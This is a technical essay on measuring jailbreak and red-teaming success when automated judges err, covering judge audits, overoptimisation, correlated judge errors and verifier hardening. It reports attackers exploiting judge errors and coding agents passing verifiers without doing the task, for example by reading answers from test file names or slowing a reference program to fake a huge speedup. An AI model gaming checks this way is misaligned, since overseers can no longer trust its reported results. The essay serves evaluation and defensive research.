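Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every target saves on expensive human labels, but it can reverse a comparison because the rates can differ between targets. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology exam questions. For one judge, J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Reusing error rates across the models made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that wrongly excluded a tie.

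Judge errors can also make the more secure of two agents look less secure. Suppose the real success rate is 20% against agent A and 10% against agent B, and the judge detects 90% of real leaks from both. Its specificity is 95% on A's replies but only 80% on B's, perhaps because B often makes up numbers that the judge mistakes for leaks. The judge then reports success rates of 22% for A and 27% for B. If the tester corrects both rates using the specificity measured on A, the estimates are 20% and 26%, so B still looks less secure, by a slightly wider margin.

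Chouldechova and colleagues give evidence that a judge's error rate can depend on the target model. In an earlier jailbreak study, two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. They also suggest that attacks that add meaningless text may confuse the target into giving replies that trigger false positives. Using the same judge for every model and attack therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

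#### Attempts and goals

The error rates and the observed rate must refer to the same unit. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity was 99% per attempt, but the reported success rate of 69.4% counted goals. Putting both into the formula gives

(0.694 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.77

The attempted correction raises the success rate to 77%, although only 18% of goals had a real leak. A judge with 99% specificity per attempt has only about 37% specificity per goal over 100 attempts, because it must correctly reject every attempt at an unbreakable goal.

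The calculation works if the tester corrects the rate per attempt before converting it to a rate per goal. The judge flags 1.178% of attempts, which gives a real rate of 0.2% per attempt and 18% per goal. This assumes that every goal is equally hard, and it requires very precise error rates. If the tester estimated the judge's specificity at 98.8% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall below zero. When real successes are this rare, checking the flagged attempts is much safer than correcting their number.

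### The error analysis in *ATTCK-R*

*ATTCK-R* shows how easily these calculations go wrong. In its human check of the judge, the judge had wrongly flagged 15 of 157 conversations without a violation and missed 18 of 122 violations. Those are error rates of 9.6% and 14.8%, which the paper rounds up to 12% and 15% to allow for uncertainty.

They then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the average reported success rate of 70.6% and give a real rate of about 70%. With their numbers, the formula gives (0.706 − 0.12)/0.73, which is 80%, so on these assumptions the reported rate is too low.

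The 80% estimate isn't reliable either. The error rates are for violations of any severity, while an attack counts as successful only if the judge finds a severe one. The unit is also different, because the attacker gets up to three tries per goal, with up to eight turns in each, and a severe verdict on any turn counts as a success.

The researchers also estimate that at most about 5% of reported successes are due entirely to judge errors. The estimate rests mainly on a 5% chance that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation, and it counts that chance only once. If the 5% applies to each turn and errors are independent, 24 turns would produce a false success on 71% of unbreakable goals. If it applies to each whole conversation, three conversations would produce a false success on 14% of such goals. In practice, a mistake probably affects several turns of the same conversation, so 71%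 is likely too high.

Even if a judge counted only 5% of failed goals as successes, more than 5% of the reported successes could be false. If the judge also detected 85% of real successes, about 35% of reported successes would be false at a real success rate of 10% per goal, but only about 4% at a real rate of 60%. The paper's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a weak target than for a robust one.

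The paper comparing ATTCK-R with other attacks argues that its comparisons are valid despite judge errors because every method used the same judge and the differences exceed the estimated error. The smallest difference is 3.4 percentage points, between ATTCK-R and X-Teaming. But the paper's description of the X-Teaming runs mentions a different judge, GPT-4o, whose scores were converted to the paper's own scale. Some of the 3.4-point difference may therefore come from the judges.

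Errors in the judge's turn-by-turn feedback change what the attacker does next. In the PIN test, a false positive could keep the attacker on a useless line of questioning, and a missed partial leak could make it abandon a promising one. The researchers acknowledge that the formula in their analysis doesn't cover this effect. They suggest repeating the attacks with another judge or having people review complete conversations, but leave both to future work.

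### How the search changes the judge's error rate

A judge's specificity measured before a search may not hold during it, because specificity is an average over different kinds of failed attacks, and the search changes how common each kind is.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes and correctly rejects refusals, but also accepts every invented PIN. In the validation sample, 15% of failures are invented PINs, so the specificity is 85%. The attacker then learns which questions produce invented PINs, and these rise to 25% of failures. The specificity is now 75%, although the judge hasn't changed. If the judge reports a success rate of 30%, a tester who uses the old specificity will estimate that the real rate is 20%, when it is actually 7.7%.

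Even without an attacker, a judge can agree with human labels less often on a full dataset than it did in validation. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a training loop that shows how one false positive can steer an attacker. Their team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trains an attacker against safeguards for financial services. In each round, it writes 12 attacks on each of four goals, and the software compares the attacks on the same goal. An attack with reward r gets the weight

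(r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

where μ is the average reward for that goal and σ is the standard deviation. A positive weight makes similar attacks more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose all 12 attacks in a group fail, but the judge mistakenly gives one a reward of 1 and gives the rest 0. The false success gets a weight of about 2.4, and each failure gets −0.22. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 11% of groups in which every attack fails would contain at least one false success. The software discards groups whose rewards are nearly identical, so with yes-or-no rewards the attacker would learn from an unbreakable goal only when the judge makes a mistake. Liu and colleagues use graded scores for their language-model judges, which usually makes the contrast smaller.

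But Liu and colleagues point out that a false success doesn't prove that the attacker has learned to exploit the judge. Random errors reward different attacks each time and tend to cancel out, while a repeatable error keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Some false successes also have nothing to do with how the judge reads a response. In the team's early tests, the causes included safeguards that were offline or that let everything through when they malfunctioned.

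The judge's precision can fall because the search is exploiting the judge's errors, or because real successes have become rarer. A tester can check for exploitation by comparing the judge's false-positive rate on failed attacks from early and late in the search. If the rate has risen, the search has moved towards failures that the judge marks as successes.

### Overoptimisation

Researchers training language models from human preferences had already studied what happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) examined reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised a language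 model's answers against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the initial rise followed the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the original. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) adds that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

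In red-teaming, the in-loop judge corresponds to the proxy, and human-verified success to the gold score. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Selecting an attacker's highest-scoring attempts can therefore be enough to cause the problem, even without training the attacker.

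The score can mislead even when the real success rate doesn't fall. The real rate may stay flat while the score climbs, as in *Reward Under Attack*, where models reached nearly perfect scores for their reasoning without becoming more accurate. The real rate may also rise more slowly than the score. The search is then still useful, but the reported improvement is too large.

The last of these patterns best fits *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. Automated judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%, or about a factor of three, but the trained attacker kept its lead when humans labelled the results. The study doesn't settle whether more training would have reduced real success. Its training rounds ended when the judge's average score on held-out requests stopped improving, so this rule couldn't catch a decline that the same judge missed.

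*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) provides a weaker test. The researchers rewarded attackers with a language-model judge, then measured success with the detectors in the scanner Garak. The trained attackers still did better than an untrained model on unfamiliar goals, so they had learned more than how to satisfy one judge's criteria. But Garak's detectors also make mistakes and can't replace human labels.

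*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that people rated responses from later stages of optimisation as no more harmful than earlier ones. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this isn't the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. However, people labelled only responses that an automated judge had flagged. If the search produced more flagged responses over time and the same share of them were real successes, the number of real successes would have increased even though average harmfulness stayed flat. To find out whether it did, people would also have to label a sample of the unflagged responses from each stage.

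## What human audits of automated judges have found

Researchers who compared automated judges with human labels have reported agreement from about 50%, which guessing could achieve, to 98%. Their studies differed in the judges tested, the responses people read, and the definitions of success they applied. Differences in the responses and definitions can create a gap this large even when the judge stays the same.

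### The largest audit

The largest of these audits is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted as a poster in 2026. The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were repeated direct requests, PAIR, Best-of-N, a gradient-based method called GCG, and a version of GCG that learns from a judge's score. People labelled 6,642 of the replies, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four purpose-built safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

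For the main comparison, the researchers picked 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and target. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time, and many judges did little better. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier judged about 45% of replies correctly for Llama 3.1 8B and about 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

A judge can do badly on such a test because its threshold for "harmful" is too high or too low. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses. For the judge JailJudge on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so no threshold would have made the judge reliable there. The attack that learns from a judge had the lowest value, which is consistent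 with reward hacking, but one judge on one target is weak evidence for that.

Two of the audit's best-known results have narrower support than the rest. The finding that Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction comes from a single setting, which the researchers present as a specific case. The second result is that human ratings of harm stayed flat as the attacks progressed. The researchers suggest that this happened because the attacks stop the target from refusing but don't make its answers more harmful, and because their own method of choosing replies had already removed most refusals from the early stages.

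### What the labels leave open

A version of StrongREJECT first scored each reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the replies that scored above 0.5. The researchers filtered the replies because most were plain refusals, and labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget without revealing many errors. As a result, the judges' accuracy was measured only on replies that passed the filter.

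Suppose that of 1,000 harmless replies, 900 are plain refusals and 100 discuss the forbidden topic at length without revealing anything harmful. Two judges each reject all the refusals, wrongly accept 90 of the 100 discussions as harmful, and detect 95% of harmful replies. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies, each judge is right 93% of the time. When the second judge sees only the replies that the first accepted, all the harmless ones it sees are long discussions. If the judges make independent errors within each type of reply, the second rejects only 10% of those discussions, and its accuracy on an equal mix falls to 52.5%.

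A judge can therefore have near-chance accuracy on a filtered sample and high accuracy on all replies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026, not the Gao of the overoptimisation study) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled replies and found it 90.1% accurate. That test favours the classifier, because the replies come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it. The hard subset matters more to readers of a red-teaming report, because every success in the report is a reply that some judge accepted.

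The paper swaps two percentages when it describes its sample, giving the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are almost certainly right, because the researchers also report that the number of replies falls as the human rating rises from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). If it falls at every step, ratings of 3 to 5, which count as harmful, can't make up more than 60% of the sample. So people rejected nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT had passed, and the sample was far from the "relatively balanced" one the researchers describe.

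The human labels measured whether the target complied, and a program that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The audit therefore can't show how many confirmed successes were useless fakes of the kind Panfilov and colleagues studied. The line between success and failure is also unclear, because a rating of 2 covers replies with "incomplete information" and a rating of 3 covers replies with "incomplete instructions". Some apparent judge errors may be disagreements about that line, although people seem to have applied it fairly consistently. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

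The audit is also a weak test of whether attacks that use a judge produce more false successes than attacks that don't. The researchers class PAIR as an attack without judge feedback, but they also describe it as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge. And StrongREJECT selected the replies for all five attacks, so even the replies to direct requests had been through a judge before people saw them.

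As a remedy, the researchers propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The judges' average accuracy is 70% on these and 57% on all the requests, though a caption gives the second figure as 53%. The researchers chose the 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same replies, so some of the gain is luck, and it would probably shrink on new replies. A tester who drops the other 59 requests learns nothing about how the target handles them.

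### A model as the reference

Erez and colleagues used a model as the reference to avoid the cost of thousands of human labels. They ran Garak's 25 attack categories against three targets and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's default judges, most of which look for keywords or patterns, judged each response, and so did Grok 4.1, using a prompt with a general definition of success. Grok and the default judges disagreed on more than half of the responses in six categories, and on 97% in one of them.

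The researchers report that accuracy rose from 72% with the default judges to 89% with Grok in the 22 categories with more than 5% disagreement. Accuracy here means agreement with a third model, GPT-5.2, which judged the responses without access to the earlier verdicts. The 72% figure isn't an estimate of Garak's overall accuracy, because the researchers selected these categories for their disagreement.

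To check GPT-5.2, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses. The model's verdicts matched 93% of the labels, with 10 false positives and 4 missed successes. Seven of the false positives came from two categories, which involve encoded text and terminal control codes. There were only eight labels per category on average, too few to establish where else GPT-5.2 is unreliable.

If the 93% holds for all the responses, GPT-5.2 is wrong about 7% of them. Grok disagrees with GPT-5.2 on 11%, so Grok's error rate is 4% if it was right every time GPT-5.2 was wrong, and 18% if it shared all of GPT-5.2's errors. Its accuracy against human labels is therefore between 82% and 96%. The same reasoning gives 65% to 79% for the default judges, so Grok is the better judge in these categories, by 3 to 31 percentage points.

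Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to ±33%, but this margin is an upper limit on the difference between two judges, not a confidence interval. For each category, they took the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew it as a margin on both sides of the success rate. Two judges' success rates differ by that full share only if every disagreement goes the same way. If they disagree on 33 of 100 responses, and one counts 17 of those as successes while the other counts the remaining 16, their rates differ by one point. By the same definition, the reported maximum should also be higher than 33 points, because in one category Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 59.5% of responses, which gives ±40.5.

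### A judge that did well

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system evolves attack programs, and a single DeepSeek model both guided the evolution and gave the final verdicts. Two people independently scored 100 of the replies the model had judged, and they agreed with its verdicts on 95 and 96 of them. The model labelled 47% of the sample as successful attacks, compared with 42% and 45% for the two people.

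The judge's errors were mostly false positives. The first person disagreed with it five times and counted five fewer successes, so all five disagreements were false positives. The second disagreed four times and counted two fewer, so three were false positives and one was a missed success. The judge's precision was 89% by the first person's labels and 94% by the second's, compared with 22% for StrongREJECT in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

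The DeepSeek model may be a better judge, but it also had an easier task. The sample included replies that it had rejected, many of them presumably clear refusals. Only the top score on a five-point scale counted as success, and both people used the same scale as the judge.

Ma and colleagues don't report separate results for the original and evolved attacks. All the false positives could have come from evolved attacks, which would mean the judge became less reliable during the search despite 95% overall agreement. Separate results would have been the most useful ones to report, because this judge decided which attacks survived.

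### Three judges without human labels

Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, in *ADVERSA*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as targets, and had the same three models score each reply from 1 to 5. The three pairs of judges gave matching scores to 41%, 52% and 60% of the 112 replies. The researchers conclude that adversarial tests should not assume a judge is reliable.

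Most of the disagreement, however, was about whether a refusal was "hard" (1) or "soft" (2), which doesn't affect whether the attack succeeded. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks the study declared. Two judges that agreed on every success but chose between 1 and 2 at random would give the same score to only half of the refusals. These percentages therefore can't be compared with 95% agreement on a yes-or-no verdict.

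Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so there is no way to tell which judge was right when they disagreed. It is also unclear whether each judge received the whole conversation. The conference paper says so, but a single-author version of *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) says the judges received only the latest reply. This would matter if an agent gave away a PIN one digit at a time, because a judge that read only the latest reply would see a single digit.

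### How the sample changes the result

Four smaller audits help explain the range. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by their resistance to attacks, *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) develops safeguards for agents, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies combinations of jailbreak defences, and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tests image-based attacks. The table lists them with the audits above.

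| Audit | Responses that people labelled | Agreement with the judge | More common judge error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | only those that another judge had accepted | 53% or 57% on average | varies by judge |
| Gao, HarmBench classifier | the classifier's own validation set | 90% | false positives |
| Ma and colleagues | a mix from all experiments | 95% and 96% | false positives |
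| *AI Security Leaderboard* | mostly a balance of judged successes and failures | 89% | missed successes |
| *Defense-as-Skill*, two judges | equal numbers of judged successes and failures | 94% and 98% | false positives |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | mostly those on which the judge contradicted itself or abstained | chance level where it contradicted itself | missed successes |
| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | extra responses near the judge's threshold | 80% | varies by condition |

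In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the judge rated each response five times. A person labelled 618 of the responses. Of these, 341 had split ratings, and only 80 came from the majority of responses on which all five ratings matched. As in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, agreement on the hard cases was no better than chance. But in this sample the person counted 494 successes and the judge 402, so hard cases don't always inflate the success rate. The researchers warn that these figures describe the sample, not the full set of responses.

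Agreement rates can also overstate a judge's precision when an audit samples equal numbers of judged successes and failures. In *Defense-as-Skill*, all the errors were false positives, so they fell entirely within the half of each sample that had been judged successful. The two judges had agreement rates of 94% and 98%, but 12% and 4% of their judged successes were false, which puts their precision at 88% and 96%.

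A sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses hides missed successes even more effectively. Suppose a judge accepts 100 responses, of which 90 are real successes, and rejects 9,900, of which 99 are real successes. The judge has missed more than half of the 189 real successes. But a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses will contain about 90 successes that the judge accepted and one that it rejected, so the judge will seem to miss about 1%. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its judges missed 23.6% of real successes, but 400 of its 600 labels came from a sample balanced in this way. If the judges rejected most of the responses in the full set, they probably missed more than 23.6% of the real successes.

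Testers can oversample difficult responses if they weight each label by the number of responses it represents. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a person labelled 250 responses, with extra ones from near the judge's threshold. The researchers then reweighted the labels to match the full set. The person and the judge agreed on only 80% of the sample, but switching to human labels changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points and left the main comparisons unchanged.

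### How base rates, rubrics and targets change it

The share of real successes in the sample affects agreement even if the judge's error rates are fixed. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. Together with the 89% agreement, these rates imply that about 41% of the labelled responses were real successes and that the judges' precision was about 96%. If only 2% of responses were real successes, the same error rates would raise agreement to 97% but lower precision to 40%, so most of the reported successes would be false.

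Audits also differ in how they count partial success. In a comparison of six published judges, Mu counts a response that people labelled "partially successful" as a success, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counts partial compliance, whereas Ma and colleagues count only full compliance. If 100 replies consist of 60 refusals, 20 partial answers and 20 full ones, a judge that counts only full answers reports a success rate of 20%, while a person who also counts partial answers reports 40%. They agree on only 80 replies, even if both have read every reply correctly, because they classify the 20 partial answers differently.

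Judges given the same instructions can apply them very differently. Gao gave three small open models the same short definition of success. They missed between 35% and 94% of the real successes in the HarmBench validation set, although most of what they flagged was real. Calculated from Gao's figures, the success rate for the same 596 replies is about 45% according to the human labels, 53% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% according to the three models. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test a frontier model, so better prompts or stronger models might do much better.

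Studies differ on whether the target model affects how hard an attack is to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that it does, with smaller models' replies slightly harder to judge. Erez and colleagues found that two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed to a similar extent on all three targets, and that the type of attack affected disagreement much more. Both findings can be true, because two judges can disagree equally often about every target and still both be wrong more often about one of them. Only human labels would reveal those shared errors.

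### Errors that judges share

Agreement among judges is weak evidence if they share mistakes, and for some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they were almost unanimous but wrong. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, the score is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when one dissents and 0 when they split evenly.

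The researchers also checked how each judge did on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Three judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right about only 17% to 30% of these replies. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Some of the overlap may come from a shared standard rather than a shared misreading, since judges that accept almost anything except a refusal will all be wrong about the same harmless replies.

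One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent judges would give an average as precise as the panel's. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of roughly 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges in that study had to recognise contradictions between texts, so the figures may not carry over to jailbreaks. If they did,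 the five models in Franco's panel would be equivalent to between two and three independent judges.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only when they ignored the correlation between judges' errors. They also found that the best voting method depends on how many judges share an error, since a majority vote can overrule a mistake shared by two of ten judges but will confirm one shared by eight. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three models agreed with GPT-5.2 slightly less often than Grok alone did (88.1% against 89.3%).

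### What a decisive comparison would need

The judge that did well in *RedDarwin* and the judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated different replies, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judges and how much from the replies. A decisive comparison would have all the judges rate the same replies, drawn from several attacks and targets and from both early and late in each search. The judges would include the one that steered the search and at least one that didn't.

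At least two people would then label a sample of the pool without knowing the judges' verdicts. They would record partial and full compliance separately, so that researchers could apply a strict or a lenient definition afterwards. Experts would check some of the harmful answers to see whether they would work. The sample would also need to include every attempt at some goals, because a judge that is right about most individual responses can still be wrong about most goals.

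Such a study would require a lot of labelling. To estimate a judge's precision to within 5 percentage points, researchers may need about 385 labelled successes for each pairing of attack and target. For 20 pairings, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that comes to 7,700 labels for a single judge, about 1,000 more than that audit collected. That total doesn't include any responses that the judge rejected.

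Missed successes are harder to count. If one in 1,000 rejected responses is a real success, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none 37% of the time. Researchers can find more by oversampling responses that one judge rejected and another accepted, then reweighting the labels to correct for the oversampling. Successes that every judge rejected will turn up only in a random sample.

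## Confirming and reporting claimed successes

At the end of a run, the tester has a list of attacks that a judge labelled as successes. Before publishing the list or changing the agent because of it, the tester needs to know how many of those labels are right. The table lists the steps in the order they have to happen.

| Step | Reason | Sign that the tester skipped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the goals, the threat model and the success rule | otherwise the tester can fit the definition of success to the results | the report defines success only as a positive label from the judge |
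| 2. Attack the checker | the attacker will find loopholes that the tester could have closed | nobody tried the judge on replies designed to fool it |
| 3. Keep the final judge out of the loop | the attacker learns to exploit any score it receives | the same judge appears as the reward and as the evaluator |
| 4. Replay each submitted attack several times on a fresh target | a single success may be luck, or depend on something left over from the search | each attack has only one transcript |
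| 5. Check validity | the attack may have used access that a real adversary lacks | among thousands of attacks, the report lists none as invalid |
| 6. Run a programmatic check if the goal allows one | code can compare the result with a fact | a model's opinion decides whether a known PIN leaked |
| 7. Have a second judge label blind | a judge that sees the first verdict may simply agree with it | the second judge's input includes the first judge's score |
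| 8. Have people label random samples of claimed successes and claimed failures | this can reveal errors that the judges share | the report shows chosen examples, or audits only the successes |

### Fixing the rules

The attack success rate depends on the list of goals as much as on the success rule. Suppose attacks succeed on 120 of 400 goals, and the tester then drops 100 of the failed goals as unsuitable. The rate rises from 30% to 40% although the agent has not changed. *AI security testing*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) AI Exchange, avoids this problem by putting objectives, scope and threat modelling before any attack.

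In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating and found that it lacked some necessary rules and had made others too broad. In one security test, it had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although a human researcher would reasonably download the program's source code. The new rule lets agents download the source code but forbids them to look up published analyses and exploits. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the models that reviewed the logs.

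### Attacking the checker

The best evidence on attacking a checker in advance comes from coding benchmarks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers, the programs that decide whether a coding agent has completed its task. They told three frontier models to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them. The models passed 323 (16%) this way, although they couldn't see the verifiers' code. In one task, an agent was supposed to write a script that diagnoses disks from their raw data, but it read the diagnosis from the names of the test files.

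The researchers close such loopholes by running three models in a loop. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, and a fixer changes the verifier to block whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the software keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the loop, but the agents that later take the test can't. Seeing the code helps the hacker find exploits that blind attempts miss. On a task from KernelBench, a benchmark that scores programs by their speed relative to a reference program, one hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 blind attempts found that trick. When the loop's hacker worked blind on another benchmark, Terminal Bench, the resulting "hardened" verifiers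 let through slightly more exploits from a human-devised set than the original verifiers did.

The main test on Terminal Bench used 77 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles in the loop, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the verifiers blind. Hardening cut the share of its attempts that passed from 39.2% to 16.7%. But in some of those passes, the model had solved the task legitimately instead of cheating as instructed. When a judge model filtered these out, hardening cut the rate from 31.5% to 12.7%. The proportional reduction was similar, at 57% without the filter and 60% with it.

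That judge was again Gemini 3 Flash, which had also built the defences. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand five honest attempts that it had flagged as cheating, and found one error and four borderline cases. So the 18.8 points also depend on how the model classifies borderline cases.

Hardening also reduced the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by using one fixed reference solution instead of the solver. Known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest solution in the test. This happened because a patch had blocked the standard way of submitting a solution, which the reference solution didn't use. A further repair brought acceptance of honest solutions back above 90%.

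For the PIN agent, the hacker would write replies that pass the check without leaking anything, such as a list of all 10,000 possible PINs. A collection of known leaks would replace the solver, and the check must still accept all of them, including a PIN written in words and a PIN spread over four replies. The collection has to be varied, or the tester will repeat the KernelBench mistake. It is unclear how much this would help a language model that judges harmful text, since such a judge often lacks the facts that a code verifier can test.

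The remaining steps are necessary even with a hardened checker. On Terminal Bench, hardening reduced the success rate of human-devised exploits from 50% to 39%.

If the tester patches the checker during the search, every earlier attempt needs a new label from the final version. Zhong and colleagues rescored one stored set of attacks against each version of a verifier. They argue that this is fair because their attackers, who were blind and got no feedback, would have submitted the same work against any version. An attacker in a feedback loop would have adapted to the new version, so rescoring its stored attacks corrects the old labels but doesn't show what it would have tried against that version.

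### Replaying the attacks

A replay restarts the target in a new conversation, with its original files and the same version and settings, and sends it the submitted attack. If the attack is a long conversation, the tester has to say whether the replay repeats the recorded messages or lets the attacker write new ones. These are different tests, because the recorded messages may stop making sense once the target gives a different answer.

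The original success doesn't belong in the replay rate, since an attack is selected for replay only if it succeeded during the search. Suppose an attack succeeds once during the search and fails in four replays. Counting all five runs gives a rate of 20%, while the replays alone give 0%.

A few replays give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, runs from 57% to 100% after five successes in five replays, and from 0% to 43% after no successes in five. An attack that works one time in ten will fail all five replays 59% of the time, so failed replays don't refute a success. If the transcript shows the real PIN, the agent leaked it, and the report should list the attack as real but unreliable. Replaying an attack also doesn't correct a faulty judge.

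An average replay rate can hide large differences between attacks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt on every test case had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success in practically every case. Some cases must therefore have been far more resistant than others, so readers need the replay rate for each attack or goal.

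### Checking validity and labelling again

The validity check compares everything the attacker did and changed with what the threat model allows. It comes before the programmatic check because code can confirm that the PIN is correct but not how the attacker got it. CAISI applies the same principle in a test where an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. If the agent causes the required damage another way, the attempt counts as a failure. A red team should also report invalid attacks, on a separate line, because they can reveal faults in the test, such as a PIN left in an old log.

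Models can do much of this review. CAISI began with model reviewers that were set to flag too many cases, reasoning that people could discard false alarms but couldn't recover missed cases. It gave the reviewers the intended solution to each task and used disagreements between models to find unclear rules. People still confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Code can check whether an attack met its goal if the goal has an observable result. Some goals don't, even when they sound concrete. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires securely deleting a file, which looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test container. The tester has to redesign such a test or leave the verdict to judges.

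When code can't determine whether a goal was met, the second judge receives the goal, the success rule, the attack and the target's full record, but no earlier verdict. Its batch should also include claimed failures, because a batch of only claimed successes could bias the judge toward confirming them. A validity reviewer can see the earlier verdict, though. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable at spotting cheating when they knew whether the agent had passed the task, since that is relevant evidence of cheating.

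A second judge also helps decide where to pay for a more expensive one. Erez and colleagues measure how often two judges disagree in each category of attack, and use a more expensive judge only where they disagree often. But two judges can make the same mistakes, so the sample that humans check still has to cover every category.

### Working out the audit

Suppose a run has 400 goals and 200 claimed successes, for a reported success rate of 50% per goal. People label 100 of the claimed successes, chosen at random, and find that 60 are real. The estimated precision is 60%. With p = 0.6, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

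(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 50% to 69%. Multiplying by the reported 50% turns the success rate into about 30%, with a range of 25% to 35%. If people had labelled only 20 claimed successes and found 12 real, the estimate would still be 30%, but the range would be 19% to 39%.

The range to report depends on what the success rate describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance. If the rate describes only this run, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%, because the auditors have settled half of the 200 claims. If it describes all goals of this kind, the range widens to about 24% to 36%, because chance also affects how many goals the judge flags. Generalizing to all such goals also requires that the 400 goals be a random sample of them.

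The estimate so far assumes that the judge missed no successes. Suppose people also label 100 of the 200 claimed failures and find that 5 were real successes. That suggests the judge missed about 10 in total, which adds 2.5 points and brings the estimate to 32.5%, with a range of about 27% to 38%.

Estimating the judge's error rates requires both samples, because the sample of claimed successes includes none of the goals that the judge rejected. The judge missed 10 of roughly 130 real successes, or 8%, and counted 80 of roughly 270 real failures as successes, or 30%.

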